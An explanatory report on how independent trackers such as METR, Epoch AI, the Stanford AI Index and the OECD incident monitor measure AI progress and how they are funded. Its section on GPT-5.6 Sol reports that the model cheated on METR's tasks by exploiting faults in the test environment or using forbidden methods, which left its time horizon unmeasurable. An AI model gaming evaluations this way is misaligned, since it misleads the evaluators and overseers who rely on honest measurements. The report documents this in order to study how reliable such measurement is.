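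Some evidence suggests that METR did not simply adopt the view of its host, Anthropic. According to KSL, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described her colleagues' study as a reader, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". About six weeks earlier, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had cited external testing to support the opposite conclusion. The later study included new internal models, so the two assessments did not cover the same evidence. Still, ten days with one model had evidently not been enough to establish how fast Anthropic as a whole was progressing.

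### A suite with too few hard tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs both access to the model and tasks that the model fails. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in the original suite took people eight hours or less. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

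The formula for the time horizon shows why long tasks matter so much. Suppose a model succeeds with probability q on tasks of length t. Its time horizon h is then

h = t × (q / (1 − q))^(1/b)

where b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a model succeeds on 80% of eight-hour tasks and b is 1, its horizon is 8 × 4 = 32 hours. If b is 0.5, the horizon is 8 × 16 = 128 hours. With many longer tasks, METR could observe where success falls to one half. Without them, it has to extend the curve beyond its data, and small errors in the slope become large errors in the result. A few extra successes have a similar effect. If the model succeeds on 90% of the eight-hour tasks instead of 80%, with b still at 1, the horizon rises from 32 hours to 72.

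This was already a problem in February. Lee points out that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

By March, AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler, though imperfectly. Such software would take a person weeks or months to write. That month, a METR staff member wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that it no longer seemed plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. The staff member also doubted that METR's evaluators could make similar software tasks fast enough to keep up.

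On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the model's time horizon as at least 16 hours. METR also warned on May 8 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The new entry therefore showed that the model was very capable, but gave no usable estimate of how far ahead it was.

### Old models as a link between suites

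After METR's January revision, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 still have only their time horizons from the old task suite, of 2, 9 and 36 seconds. The earliest model measured on the new suite is GPT-4, from March 2023, so METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2019 depends on the old suite for the first four years.

METR also skipped some models that were far behind the best at release, since new values were unlikely to change the trend. That was a sensible use of limited staff time, but METR cannot go back and test a skipped model once its developer retires it.

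Open-weight models would be a safer link, because anyone can keep a copy. METR has measured several, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. But keeping the weights does not guarantee the same test conditions. To protect its private tasks, METR needs a hosting company that keeps no data. The company must also run the model correctly and reliably.

An old model also has to be good enough for the new tasks. GPT-4, with a horizon of a few minutes, would probably fail every task that takes people a week, so METR couldn't use its score to tell how hard those tasks are. The most useful model for linking the old and new suites is a recent one that solves some of the hard tasks in each and fails others. The strongest of these have mostly been closed models, which their developers can withdraw. METR could reduce this risk by running such models on new tasks before their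 developers retire them, as it did with o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the effect of cheating

In June, METR ran Sol on the suite and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its basic agent software. METR counts a run as cheating when the model raises its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating runs.

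| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. At a doubling time of four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress. The interval in the middle row reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

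Each treatment has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which may be wrong. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Excluding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks it most needed. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement.

METR nevertheless judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. That may be enough to decide whether the model is dangerous, but it does not extend the series, because a judgement based partly on the trend cannot be evidence that the trend has continued.

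Cheating also makes future comparisons less certain. METR believes the rate of cheating depends partly on the instructions in its agent software and the wording of tasks. If it rewrites those instructions, a model's time horizon could change even if its ability has not. Stricter checks could have the same effect, since each newly detected case turns a success into a failure. To compare models fairly, METR would need to apply the same checks to old and new runs. For retired models, it can do this only if it has kept full records of the runs.

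### Why the gap lasted so long

METR added new models to its series on 15 dates between March 2025 and May 8, 2026, never more than 72 days apart. The next usable update came 196 days after the last of these, the Mythos entry. That entry was outside the reliable range, so the gap is just over seven months if measured from April 15, when METR added Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The immediate causes of this gap were tasks that had become too easy and a model that cheated on many of the rest. A shortage of access does not explain it, since METR had two versions of Sol, with its raw chain of thought, and still could not produce a robust value. METR also tested Claude Opus 5.5 and worked inside Anthropic during these months. More money might have paid for long tasks sooner.

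Limited staff time may have lengthened the gap. In the same period, METR studied Anthropic's acceleration and, according to The Indian Express, investigated several hacking incidents involving AI agents. The questions were urgent, but an organisation of about 30 people had to take time from other work to answer them.

METR also tried a measure that does not require a long list of tasks. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, where volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. It estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1% gain in speed, which would cost roughly $2,500. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to find improvements. Their estimated expenditure horizons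 ranged from zero to $3,300, and only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did meaningfully well.

This method gives credit for partial progress, so one task can distinguish between models that would all pass or all fail an ordinary test. But the human cost estimate came from two contributors' recollections and an AI model's estimates, and METR called it very uncertain. The results are also in dollars and cover a single task, so they cannot fill the gap in the time-horizon series.

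### The November update

The November 20 update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and restored a usable estimate for frontier models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

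If a work week is 40 hours, Astra's horizon is about 3.3 times the 12 hours that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6. The two models came out about seven months apart, which implies a doubling time of four months. This fits the reported trend, but the comparison is weak because the two values come from different task sets and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide enough to include 40 hours. The evidence for continued exponential growth therefore has to come from the whole set of models rather than from this pair.

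The times people take to complete the longest tasks are also less certain, and Newsroom America describes them as estimates. Estimating is much cheaper than paying someone to work for weeks, but it makes the upper end of the scale depend more on METR's judgement than the lower end does.

METR also added tasks that require judgement, because success on work that software can check automatically may not carry over to research. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Claude Opus 5.5 and other new models were rated "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

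Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised by the weak results. OpenAI reported a similar difference that week, with its models doing worse on real work from employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite.

These ratings cannot go on the same scale as the time horizon because they have no human completion time and depend on what a small group of researchers considers a good design. If those researchers leave or raise their standards, the same design will be rated differently. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

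Nine days after the update, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in the human times could affect METR's results, in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as exact, even when few people tried it or some failed. Adding this uncertainty to the calculation changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. But taking failed human attempts into account raised individual horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

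The reanalysis is recent and an AI system wrote nearly all of its code, so it needs checking. Its result is plausible because an error that multiplies every human time by the same amount changes all the horizons by the same factor and doesn't affect the doubling time. But an error that grows with task length would change the trend. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled testers, those tasks would appear shorter than they are for a typical professional, and progress would look slower than it was. The analyst has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

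## The donors behind the independent trackers

Epoch AI relies on one grantmaker and METR on a wider group of donors, but a handful of funders supply most of the money in their field. The sums below are rough public estimates of what the largest funders give to AI safety as a whole, including technical research, training and policy work. Only a small part of that money goes to measurement.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
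|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mostly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit |
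| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |

Five smaller funders bring the 2025 total to about $550 million, of which Coefficient supplied roughly 70%. The true total is probably a little lower, because some of these funders give to each other and the same money can be counted twice.

The 2026 estimates would reduce Coefficient's share to under 60%, but they are less reliable. The Longview figure is double what Longview moved in the first half of the year. In March, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time helping start new organisations that could absorb more money later. By September, Coefficient was on track to give $2 billion to all causes, so $1 billion for AI safety would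 be half of its giving.

Epoch AI received about $8.6 million from Coefficient in 2025, roughly 2% of Coefficient's estimated AI safety giving. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, received $36 million in a single grant that November. Coefficient could therefore afford to keep funding Epoch even if it made deep cuts elsewhere, but whether it would do so depends on how much it values the measurements.

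### Facebook money and Anthropic shares

Coefficient has given away $7 billion so far, mostly from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Moskovitz and his wife, Tuna, according to Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff and works closely with Coefficient, as Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* explains. In 2025 Coefficient more than doubled the money it directed from other donors, to over $200 million, but Good Ventures still supplied about four fifths of the total.

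Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic. Longterm Wiki estimates his stake at 0.8% to 2.5% of the company, worth $3 billion to $9 billion in January 2026. It also reports that he moved $500 million of the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's stock-market listing, a stake of the same percentage would be worth $12 billion to $37.5 billion, although new shares will have diluted early investors. The estimate is too rough to show how much of Good Ventures' future giving depends on Anthropic.

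Anthropic's founders and employees are likely to become a much larger source of donations. The seven founders own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Before the listing, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI going public would create $370 billion in charitable assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, it would come to nearly $40 billion, about 70 times the 2025 total for AI safety, though most of it would presumably go to other causes.

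Smith reports that Anthropic executives favour Coefficient, and many of the new donors may give through it. Coefficient would then depend less on one couple but more on one company's share price. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, rejects the label "Anthropic Foundation" and says he has no idea how large the new donations will be, because they depend on many individuals' choices.

### If AI shares fall

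Suppose a donor gives away a fixed percentage of its assets each year and holds a fraction f of them in AI shares. If those shares lose a fraction d of their value and its other assets hold steady, its giving falls by f × d. A donor with 30% of its assets in AI shares would give 15% less after the shares halved. A donor with everything in one AI company would give 50% less. The OpenAI Foundation is probably close to that extreme, as are many Anthropic employees. Before the listing, would-be buyers had trouble finding employees who wanted to sell, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

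A fall of that size would not be unusual. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites a study by the financial firm Truist of 32 of the largest stock-market listings, in which more than half of the shares fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that in early October prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion, but after technology shares fell on November 5 some considered a valuation of $1.1 trillion. The shares then rose 17% on their first day, November 19, even though the Nasdaq had lost more than 11% since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

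In a slump, Epoch's main donor might have less to give, Epoch's own AI stocks would lose value, and its industry clients might buy less research. The $22.7 million grant that Epoch AI lists for October 2026 should delay the effect, probably until 2028 if Coefficient has already paid it or pays it as promised. METR is probably less exposed, because it has a wider range of donors and refuses gifts from AI company employees. It could still suffer if its donors lost money in a wider market fall.

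Even if Anthropic's shares halved from the offer price, the founders would still have about $75 billion. If they gave 1% of that to AI safety each year, they would provide $750 million a year, more than all the funders above gave in 2025. The founders may choose other causes, and trackers may not want their money. But a slump that ended within a year or two would probably make trackers scale back planned growth before it threatened the series they already publish. The danger would be greater for a tracker that had hired staff expecting donations that never came.

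### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

AI safety groups have already lost a major donor at short notice. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year and had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million by June (American Bankruptcy Institute, 2023, summarizing a Reuters report). It had earmarked about $30 million for AI safety. To move money quickly, the fund held an open call for applications and also let outside experts recommend grants (FTX Future Fund, 2022).

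FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, and the fund's whole team resigned the same day. A person familiar with the matter told Financial Advisor that about $90 million in promised grants would never arrive. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions from FTX's customers, and a bankruptcy court might order groups that had already received grants to repay them. Some researchers tried to return the money voluntarily.

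The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where METR began as the evaluations team, received $1.25 million from FTX. ARC concluded in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, even if the law might allow ARC to keep it. It set the money aside and returned it to the bankruptcy estate in 2024, less legal and administrative costs. ARC called this an easy decision because it had spent little of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. The evaluations team still published its first report four months after FTX collapsed.

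Epoch AI seems to have avoided the problem altogether. Its *2022 impact report* mentions only the $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called. Our World in Data, which publishes long-running statistics on many subjects, had turned down a Future Fund grant after its trustees examined the donor, according to Fortune (2022). That check was better protection than Epoch's reliance on a single donor that happened to survive.

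Open Philanthropy invited some of the groups that had lost money to apply for funding. It held them to its usual standard, which it expected to raise, and warned that a sizeable fraction might not meet it. It offered no insurance against repayment claims. It granted $350,000 over three years for research on neural networks at the University of Maryland. It also reported giving $753,162 to help individuals who had lost Future Fund grants to change careers, and recorded its rescue grants to organisations separately. The rescue made the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy, which was already its largest donor.

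FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reports that the bankruptcy estate sold the stake for $884 million to repay customers. FTX's failure is an imperfect guide to the effects of a crash in AI shares. It put past grants at risk as well as future ones, whereas a crash would not force anyone to return donations from legitimately earned shares. But a crash could hurt many donors at once, including those that might otherwise replace lost funding. Funders other than Coefficient gave an estimated total of about $150 million in 2025, so they would have had to nearly quadruple their giving to replace its $400 million.

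### AI Impacts, a tracker that shrank

AI Impacts, a nonprofit founded in 2014, runs a survey of what experts expect from AI. By July 2022 it had received at least $955,000, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. About a quarter came from the Future Fund, which supported the survey. Open Philanthropy later gave almost four times as much, with $345,000 for the survey and, in 2023, $620,000 for general support.

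They were not enough to secure the organisation's future. On its donation page, AI Impacts describes itself as "not fully funded through 2023" and directs donors to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older AI safety nonprofit where new work on AI Impacts now takes place. It gives no reason there for the move. A shortage of grants is a plausible cause, but staff may have left or chosen other work. AI Impacts' other named supporters included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so even a tracker backed by several of the field's main donors could run short of money.

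Apart Research, which is not a tracker, came close to shutting down for lack of money. It considered its funding unusually diverse, but for general costs it depended mostly on Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). It expected to win another LTFF grant because it had done better than planned with the last one, but the LTFF was short of money and turned it down. Slow replies from funders left Apart little time to look elsewhere. A tracker in the same position might have to lay off staff before it could find another donor, even if its work was good.

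### Whose outlook, and whose money?

Critics worry that shared donors give trackers a shared view of AI. The people involved do overlap. Ajeya Cotra worked on AI strategy at Coefficient until 2025 and is now at METR. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has joined the company. Some effective altruists fear that people who hope to receive Anthropic money will go easier on the company than on OpenAI.

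The published scores show little sign of this. Epoch placed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in September, although Anthropic executives favour Epoch's main donor. METR, which does not list Coefficient as a supporter, criticised Anthropic for understating how fast it was moving. A shared outlook is more likely to affect what the trackers measure, which no change to the scoring method would correct. A donor who worries about rapid progress has good reason to fund measurements of the most capable models, and less reason to fund a series on, for example, how often AI tools fail in ordinary offices.

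Coefficient Giving argues that funders should not treat grantees as subcontractors for the funder's plan, because grantees often know their field better. In line with this, most of its money for Epoch is general support. The measurements have also influenced the donor. Berger writes that he kept expecting AI progress to slow until evidence including Epoch's index and METR's time horizon changed his mind. This risks circularity, because results that show rapid progress also strengthen the case for funding the people who produce them. A better test of editorial freedom would be whether a tracker kept its grants after finding a long slowdown, but the main series have not shown such a slowdown so far.

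Defenders of grants also point out that a grant can last several years. Epoch's $4.1 million grant was for two years and the University of Maryland's was for three. Such terms let a tracker plan, but promised money depends on the donor staying solvent, as the Future Fund's grantees discovered. The end of a grant can be a problem even with a solvent donor, as it was for AI Impacts. A tracker would be safer if it held the money in its own account and its grants did not all come up for renewal in the same year.

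The strongest case for grants is that without them, trackers might depend on money from the companies they measure. When OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, it obtained ownership of the problems and a say over when Epoch could name OpenAI as the funder. A donor with no stake in the results would have had less reason to ask for either. But Epoch had a generous donor and still took OpenAI's money, so grants make it possible for a tracker to refuse company money but do not guarantee that it will.

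Donors' money is also becoming harder to distinguish from company money. The OpenAI Foundation is legally a charity, but its wealth depends on the value of OpenAI, whose models the trackers rank. METR's rule on gifts from employees, as worded, does not cover an outside investor with billions of dollars in Anthropic shares, who could lose far more from a bad result than most employees.

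## The Stanford AI Index and the OECD observatory: series compiled from other people's data

The AI Index and the OECD's AI observatory take few measurements themselves. A team at Stanford compiles the AI Index's charts from databases, surveys and leaderboards that other organisations run. The OECD counts AI incidents in news articles that a commercial service collects. Neither needs pre-release access to models, but their series would be disrupted if a supplier closed, restricted its data or changed its method.

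### Nine editions at Stanford

The AI Index began within the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-term Stanford project, and published its first report in 2017. It later moved into HAI, which Stanford founded in 2019. The 2019 edition came out that December and the next in March 2021, about three months later than a yearly schedule would have put it. That edition was dated 2021, so there is no 2020 edition. New editions now appear each spring.

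Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* is the ninth edition. Its more than 400 pages cover subjects from computing power and patents to medicine, education and public opinion. Stanford HAI invites unrestricted gifts to the institute as a whole, so the Index may have to compete with other HAI programmes for that money.

The 2026 report shows its supporters' logos but not how much each gave. A summary by Business Data Solutions, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)*, lists them as Google, OpenAI, the US National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy, the data company Quid and, new in 2026, the technology services company Infosys. The summary gets some other details of the report wrong, so this list may also contain errors. If the list is right, the supporters include Google and OpenAI, whose models the Index compares, and Epoch AI's main donor, listed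 under its old name, Open Philanthropy. Outsiders cannot tell whether any one supporter pays for most of the work.

The 18-member steering committee also includes people from AI companies, among them Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who also lists an affiliation with the OECD, and James Manyika of Google. Stanford HAI describes the Index as independent and points out that organisations with a stake in AI's success produce much of the field's data. These ties do not show that any company has influenced a chart. Since most charts reproduce someone else's numbers, a supporter or committee member would have more influence over which subjects the Index covers than over the values it reports.

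The report names only seven staff and researchers, two of them students. For 2026, Sha Sajadieh replaced Nestor Maslej as editor-in-chief, and Yolanda Gil joined the committee's chair, Raymond Perrault, as co-chair. Stanford HAI (2026) also announced six new committee members and two departures. Maslej stayed on as an affiliated researcher, so Sajadieh could still ask him how the team had made earlier charts.

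### Epoch's list of notable models

The 2026 report credits seven organisations with supplying data: Epoch AI, GitHub, LinkedIn, Lightcast, McKinsey, Quid and Zeki. Microsoft owns GitHub and LinkedIn, so one decision by Microsoft could remove two of these suppliers.

The AI Index report opens with charts that count "notable" AI models, using data from Epoch. Epoch's staff choose the models by hand, using criteria such as state-of-the-art results, historical significance and citations. They counted 102 models for 2025, 93 of them from companies. The United States produced 59, China 35 and South Korea 8.

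These counts change after publication because Epoch keeps adding older models to its database. The 2025 edition of the AI Index counted 40 notable American models for 2024. The 2026 edition gives 59 for 2025 and reports that this was a decline, so Epoch must have added at least 20 American models from 2024. A reader who took one number from each edition would wrongly conclude that the count rose by almost half. Stanford avoids this error by using a single snapshot of Epoch's data for the whole chart, and it warns readers that totals may differ between editions.

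Even charts within the 2026 edition can seem inconsistent. One chart groups models by how their developers released them and shows 98 models for 2024 and 102 for 2025, but the chapter reports fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. Stanford explains that Epoch has not classified every model in its database by release type. The two charts are consistent if several models from 2024 are still unclassified.

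If Epoch closed, Stanford could copy the open database and continue the list, but it would need staff to maintain it and decide which models were notable. If they used looser criteria than Epoch, a country could appear to be producing more models even if its output hadn't changed. The Index would also lose a source of new training-compute estimates. If Epoch's main donor also supports the Index, Stanford could lose both that funding and Epoch's data if the donor withdrew.

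### What developers leave blank

Reported parameter counts in Epoch's data have stayed near one trillion for three years. Stanford thinks this probably understates real growth, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the size of several of their largest models. Developers did not release the training code for 81 of the 102 notable models of 2025, and only four models had open-source code.

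The team also checked which benchmark results developers had reported for seven well-known models. Developers had reported 36 of 63 possible results on nine tests of general capability, but 5 of 63 on nine tests of safety and other aspects of responsible AI. Three of those five were for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Stanford notes that companies run internal safety tests but rarely publish results that outsiders can compare. The team can record which results are missing, but it would have to run the tests itself to fill them in.

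The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a separate project by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures disclosure more broadly, scoring large developers on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, with companies especially secretive about training data and training compute. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. But the researchers had changed some indicators and added companies, including xAI, so the fall overstates how much the companies scored in both years had cut back their disclosure.

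### A survey and a leaderboard

Some suppliers would be harder to replace than Epoch. Stanford and the consulting firm McKinsey have twice surveyed business leaders about how far their organisations have adopted responsible AI practices. The average score rose from 2.0 in 2024 to 2.3 in 2025 on a four-point scale. The survey has no responses from China.

In each year of the same survey, 8% of organisations reported having had any AI incidents. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, but the size of that rise is uncertain because the group is small. If each survey had 1,000 respondents, about 80 would have reported incidents, and the 20-point rise would have a margin of error of about 15 points.

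The 2025 survey also added unintended actions by AI systems and misuse of resources to the list of risks that respondents choose from, so neither has a value for 2024. New options can also affect the figures for the old ones if some respondents would previously have put the same worry under another heading.

If McKinsey stopped its survey, Stanford could ask a different group of businesses the same questions. But a difference between the last McKinsey result and the first new one might come from the change of respondents, and nobody could go back and survey the new group in 2025. Running both surveys in the same year would solve this, but only if McKinsey gave enough notice. McKinsey also has a commercial interest in AI because it advises companies on it.

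A chart from the company Vectara is already hard to compare between editions. Vectara measures how often language models add false information when they summarise documents. The leading models had error rates of 1.3% to 2.9% in the 2025 edition, and the top 15 had rates of 1.8% to 5.4% in the 2026 edition. Stanford explains that the results reflect a different set of models.

That explanation is incomplete. If a leaderboard keeps its old entries and its old test, the best score cannot get worse, because last year's winner would still be listed. Vectara must therefore have removed the earlier leaders, changed the test or rescored the models. A reader who joined the two ranges would wrongly conclude that the best models had become less accurate.

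The 2026 edition adds a second measure of false answers, from the company Artificial Analysis, on which models score between 22% and 94%. This one tests knowledge, whereas Vectara's tests summarising. Stanford warns that the two scales are not directly comparable, so the new measure could not continue Vectara's series if Vectara stopped.

Stanford has more control over the series it compiles itself. To count research papers that use AI in the natural sciences, the team searched the Web of Science, a subscription database, on March 20, 2026. It published its search terms, so another team with a subscription could repeat the count.

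### How the OECD pays for its observatory

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, opened its AI observatory in 2020. In 2024 it joined with the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that included countries outside the OECD, such as India and Brazil.

Member governments pay the OECD annual dues, called assessed contributions, which depend largely on the size of their economies. Governments and foundations can add voluntary contributions for particular projects. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supports the observatory's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, and the monitor uses Microsoft's Azure service to process the data.

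Dues from 38 governments are a broader funding base than a single donor. Voluntary contributions let a new project start without waiting for members to raise their dues, but they can end while the project still needs maintenance. The incident monitor has to run every day, and if the foundation withdrew its funding, the OECD would have to find another donor or use money that members might want for something else.

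### How a news article becomes an incident

The OECD distinguishes incidents, in which an AI system has led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. Harm includes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

The process starts with Event Registry, a commercial service that handles more than 150,000 news articles a day. It groups articles about the same happening into an "event" and tags each event with topics. The OECD's software retrieves about 1,000 events a day with tags such as "machine learning", "facial recognition" or "self-driving car".

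OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then reads each event's summary and removes events that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger model, GPT-4o, classifies the rest. The software applies the same two steps to the individual articles and gives the event whichever label most of them received. If two of three articles describe a hazard, an event that GPT-4o had classified as an incident becomes a hazard. If no article describes either, the software removes the event.

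Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, uses three leading articles from different outlets to write a title and summary and record details such as the country and type of harm. The software then finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries and uses o3-mini to determine whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, the software adds a new entry to the monitor.

The software collects articles for four days after an event. The OECD warns that later coverage is likely to look like a separate event, so a court case or scandal that returns to the news could be counted twice.

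Before November 2024, Event Registry used an older kind of language model to decide whether a sentence linked two names, such as a company and its product, to an AI incident. The OECD's *Event Registry data* explains that the definition was also wider then, and included AI systems that merely failed to perform as expected. The OECD is now reclassifying the older events with the new method. This is the right remedy, and it is easier for the OECD than for METR, because old news articles remain available more often than retired AI models do. Until the OECD finishes, a trend that crosses November 2024 mixes two definitions.

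### When the count changes but the world does not

The number of entries depends on three things: how many incidents the press reports, how many other AI stories the feed contains, and how often the software makes mistakes. If there are N events a day and T of them are real incidents or hazards, the expected count is

C = r × T + f × (N − T)

where r is the share of real ones that the software finds and f is the share of unrelated events that it includes by mistake. Because unrelated events are so numerous, a small change in f can have a large effect. The table takes the OECD's figure of about 1,000 events a day and assumes that the software finds 90% of the real ones. The other inputs are invented.

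| What happens | Events (N) | Real incidents or hazards (T) | False-positive rate (f) | Count (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 10 |
| The real number doubles | 1,000 | 20 | 0.1% | 19 |
| The classifier becomes less strict | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 19 |
| The less strict classifier also gets twice as much AI news | 2,000 | 10 | 1% | 29 |

A less strict classifier can produce the same rise as a real doubling. The OECD's description of the new method gives no error rates, so readers cannot tell how large this effect might be.

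It did publish tests of the old classifier. The software found 90% of the real incidents, and 89% of the sentences it selected were correct. The 89% does not show what share of the monitor's entries were genuine, because incidents are rare in the news but the test set contained 245 positive examples and 94 negative ones. The published rates imply that the classifier wrongly accepted roughly 27 of the 94 negatives, or 29%. The rate for ordinary news should have been much lower, because the testers had chosen negatives that resembled incidents.

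A change of AI model could shift the count in the same way. The OECD relies on three OpenAI models, and if OpenAI retired them, their replacements might classify stories differently. The OECD seems to have changed the software at least once already, since it dates the current method to November 2024 but OpenAI did not release o3-mini until January 2025. The OECD uses o3-mini to group related stories, so switching to it could have changed the number of entries. The OECD could protect the series by running old and new models on the same months of news and publishing both counts.

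The news feed can change as well. In its account of the monitor's launch, the OECD gives a figure of more than a million stories a day from 150,000 sources, but its current description gives 150,000 articles a day. The documentation of the old method mentions English articles, while Stanford HAI describes the current process as multilingual. Some of these differences may just be loose wording. But if the feed did change, adding languages would have raised the count even without any additional harm from AI.

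The OECD also gives two daily averages for incidents and hazards on the same page, about 10 and about 30. It does not explain the difference, which could come from different periods or different stages of the process.

### Two incident counts that both rely on the press

The AI Index uses the OECD's monitor as one of its sources. In January 2026 the monitor showed 435 incidents. The AI Incident Database, Stanford's main source on the subject, recorded 362 in all of 2025. Human editors review each case for the database, which makes its records more reliable but also makes it slower and biases it towards English-language media.

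Stanford notes that both sources show a sharp increase. The database's count rose 55% from 2024 to 2025. Both sources depend on news coverage, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. TIME reports that growing media attention explains part of the database's rise.

One way to allow for this is to look at proportions. The OECD notes on the monitor's page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even as they have received more attention. That could mean AI has become safer relative to its use, or that newspapers carry many more stories about AI companies' profits and share prices. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. A general increase in reporting would not distort those shares, but a burst of interest in one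 theme would make all the others appear to decline.

The OECD plans to let people submit incidents directly, in the format set out in its *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025). It also plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. These sources would make it less dependent on the press and on Event Registry, but they would also raise the count as soon as they were added. To continue the old series, the OECD would need to keep a separate total for news reports.

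### Capability indicators

In 2025 the OECD also introduced AI capability indicators, which compare AI with humans on nine abilities, including language, problem solving and handling objects. Experts rate AI on a five-level scale for each ability. The ratings will form a series only if experts repeat them on the same scales.

The indicators have only five levels, so a rating can stay the same while models improve considerably. This makes them better suited to slow decisions, such as what schools should teach, than to following the most capable models. The ratings also depend on experts' judgement, so the OECD would need some of the same experts, or detailed notes on how they reached their ratings, to keep the levels consistent.

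### American money and a dispute about tax

The United States, the OECD's largest contributor, pays roughly a fifth of members' assessed dues. In July 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives proposed cutting this funding because they objected to the OECD's work on international taxation, which they said targeted American companies (Financial News (2025), citing the Financial Times). A tracker inside a large organisation can therefore lose funding over a dispute that has nothing to do with AI.

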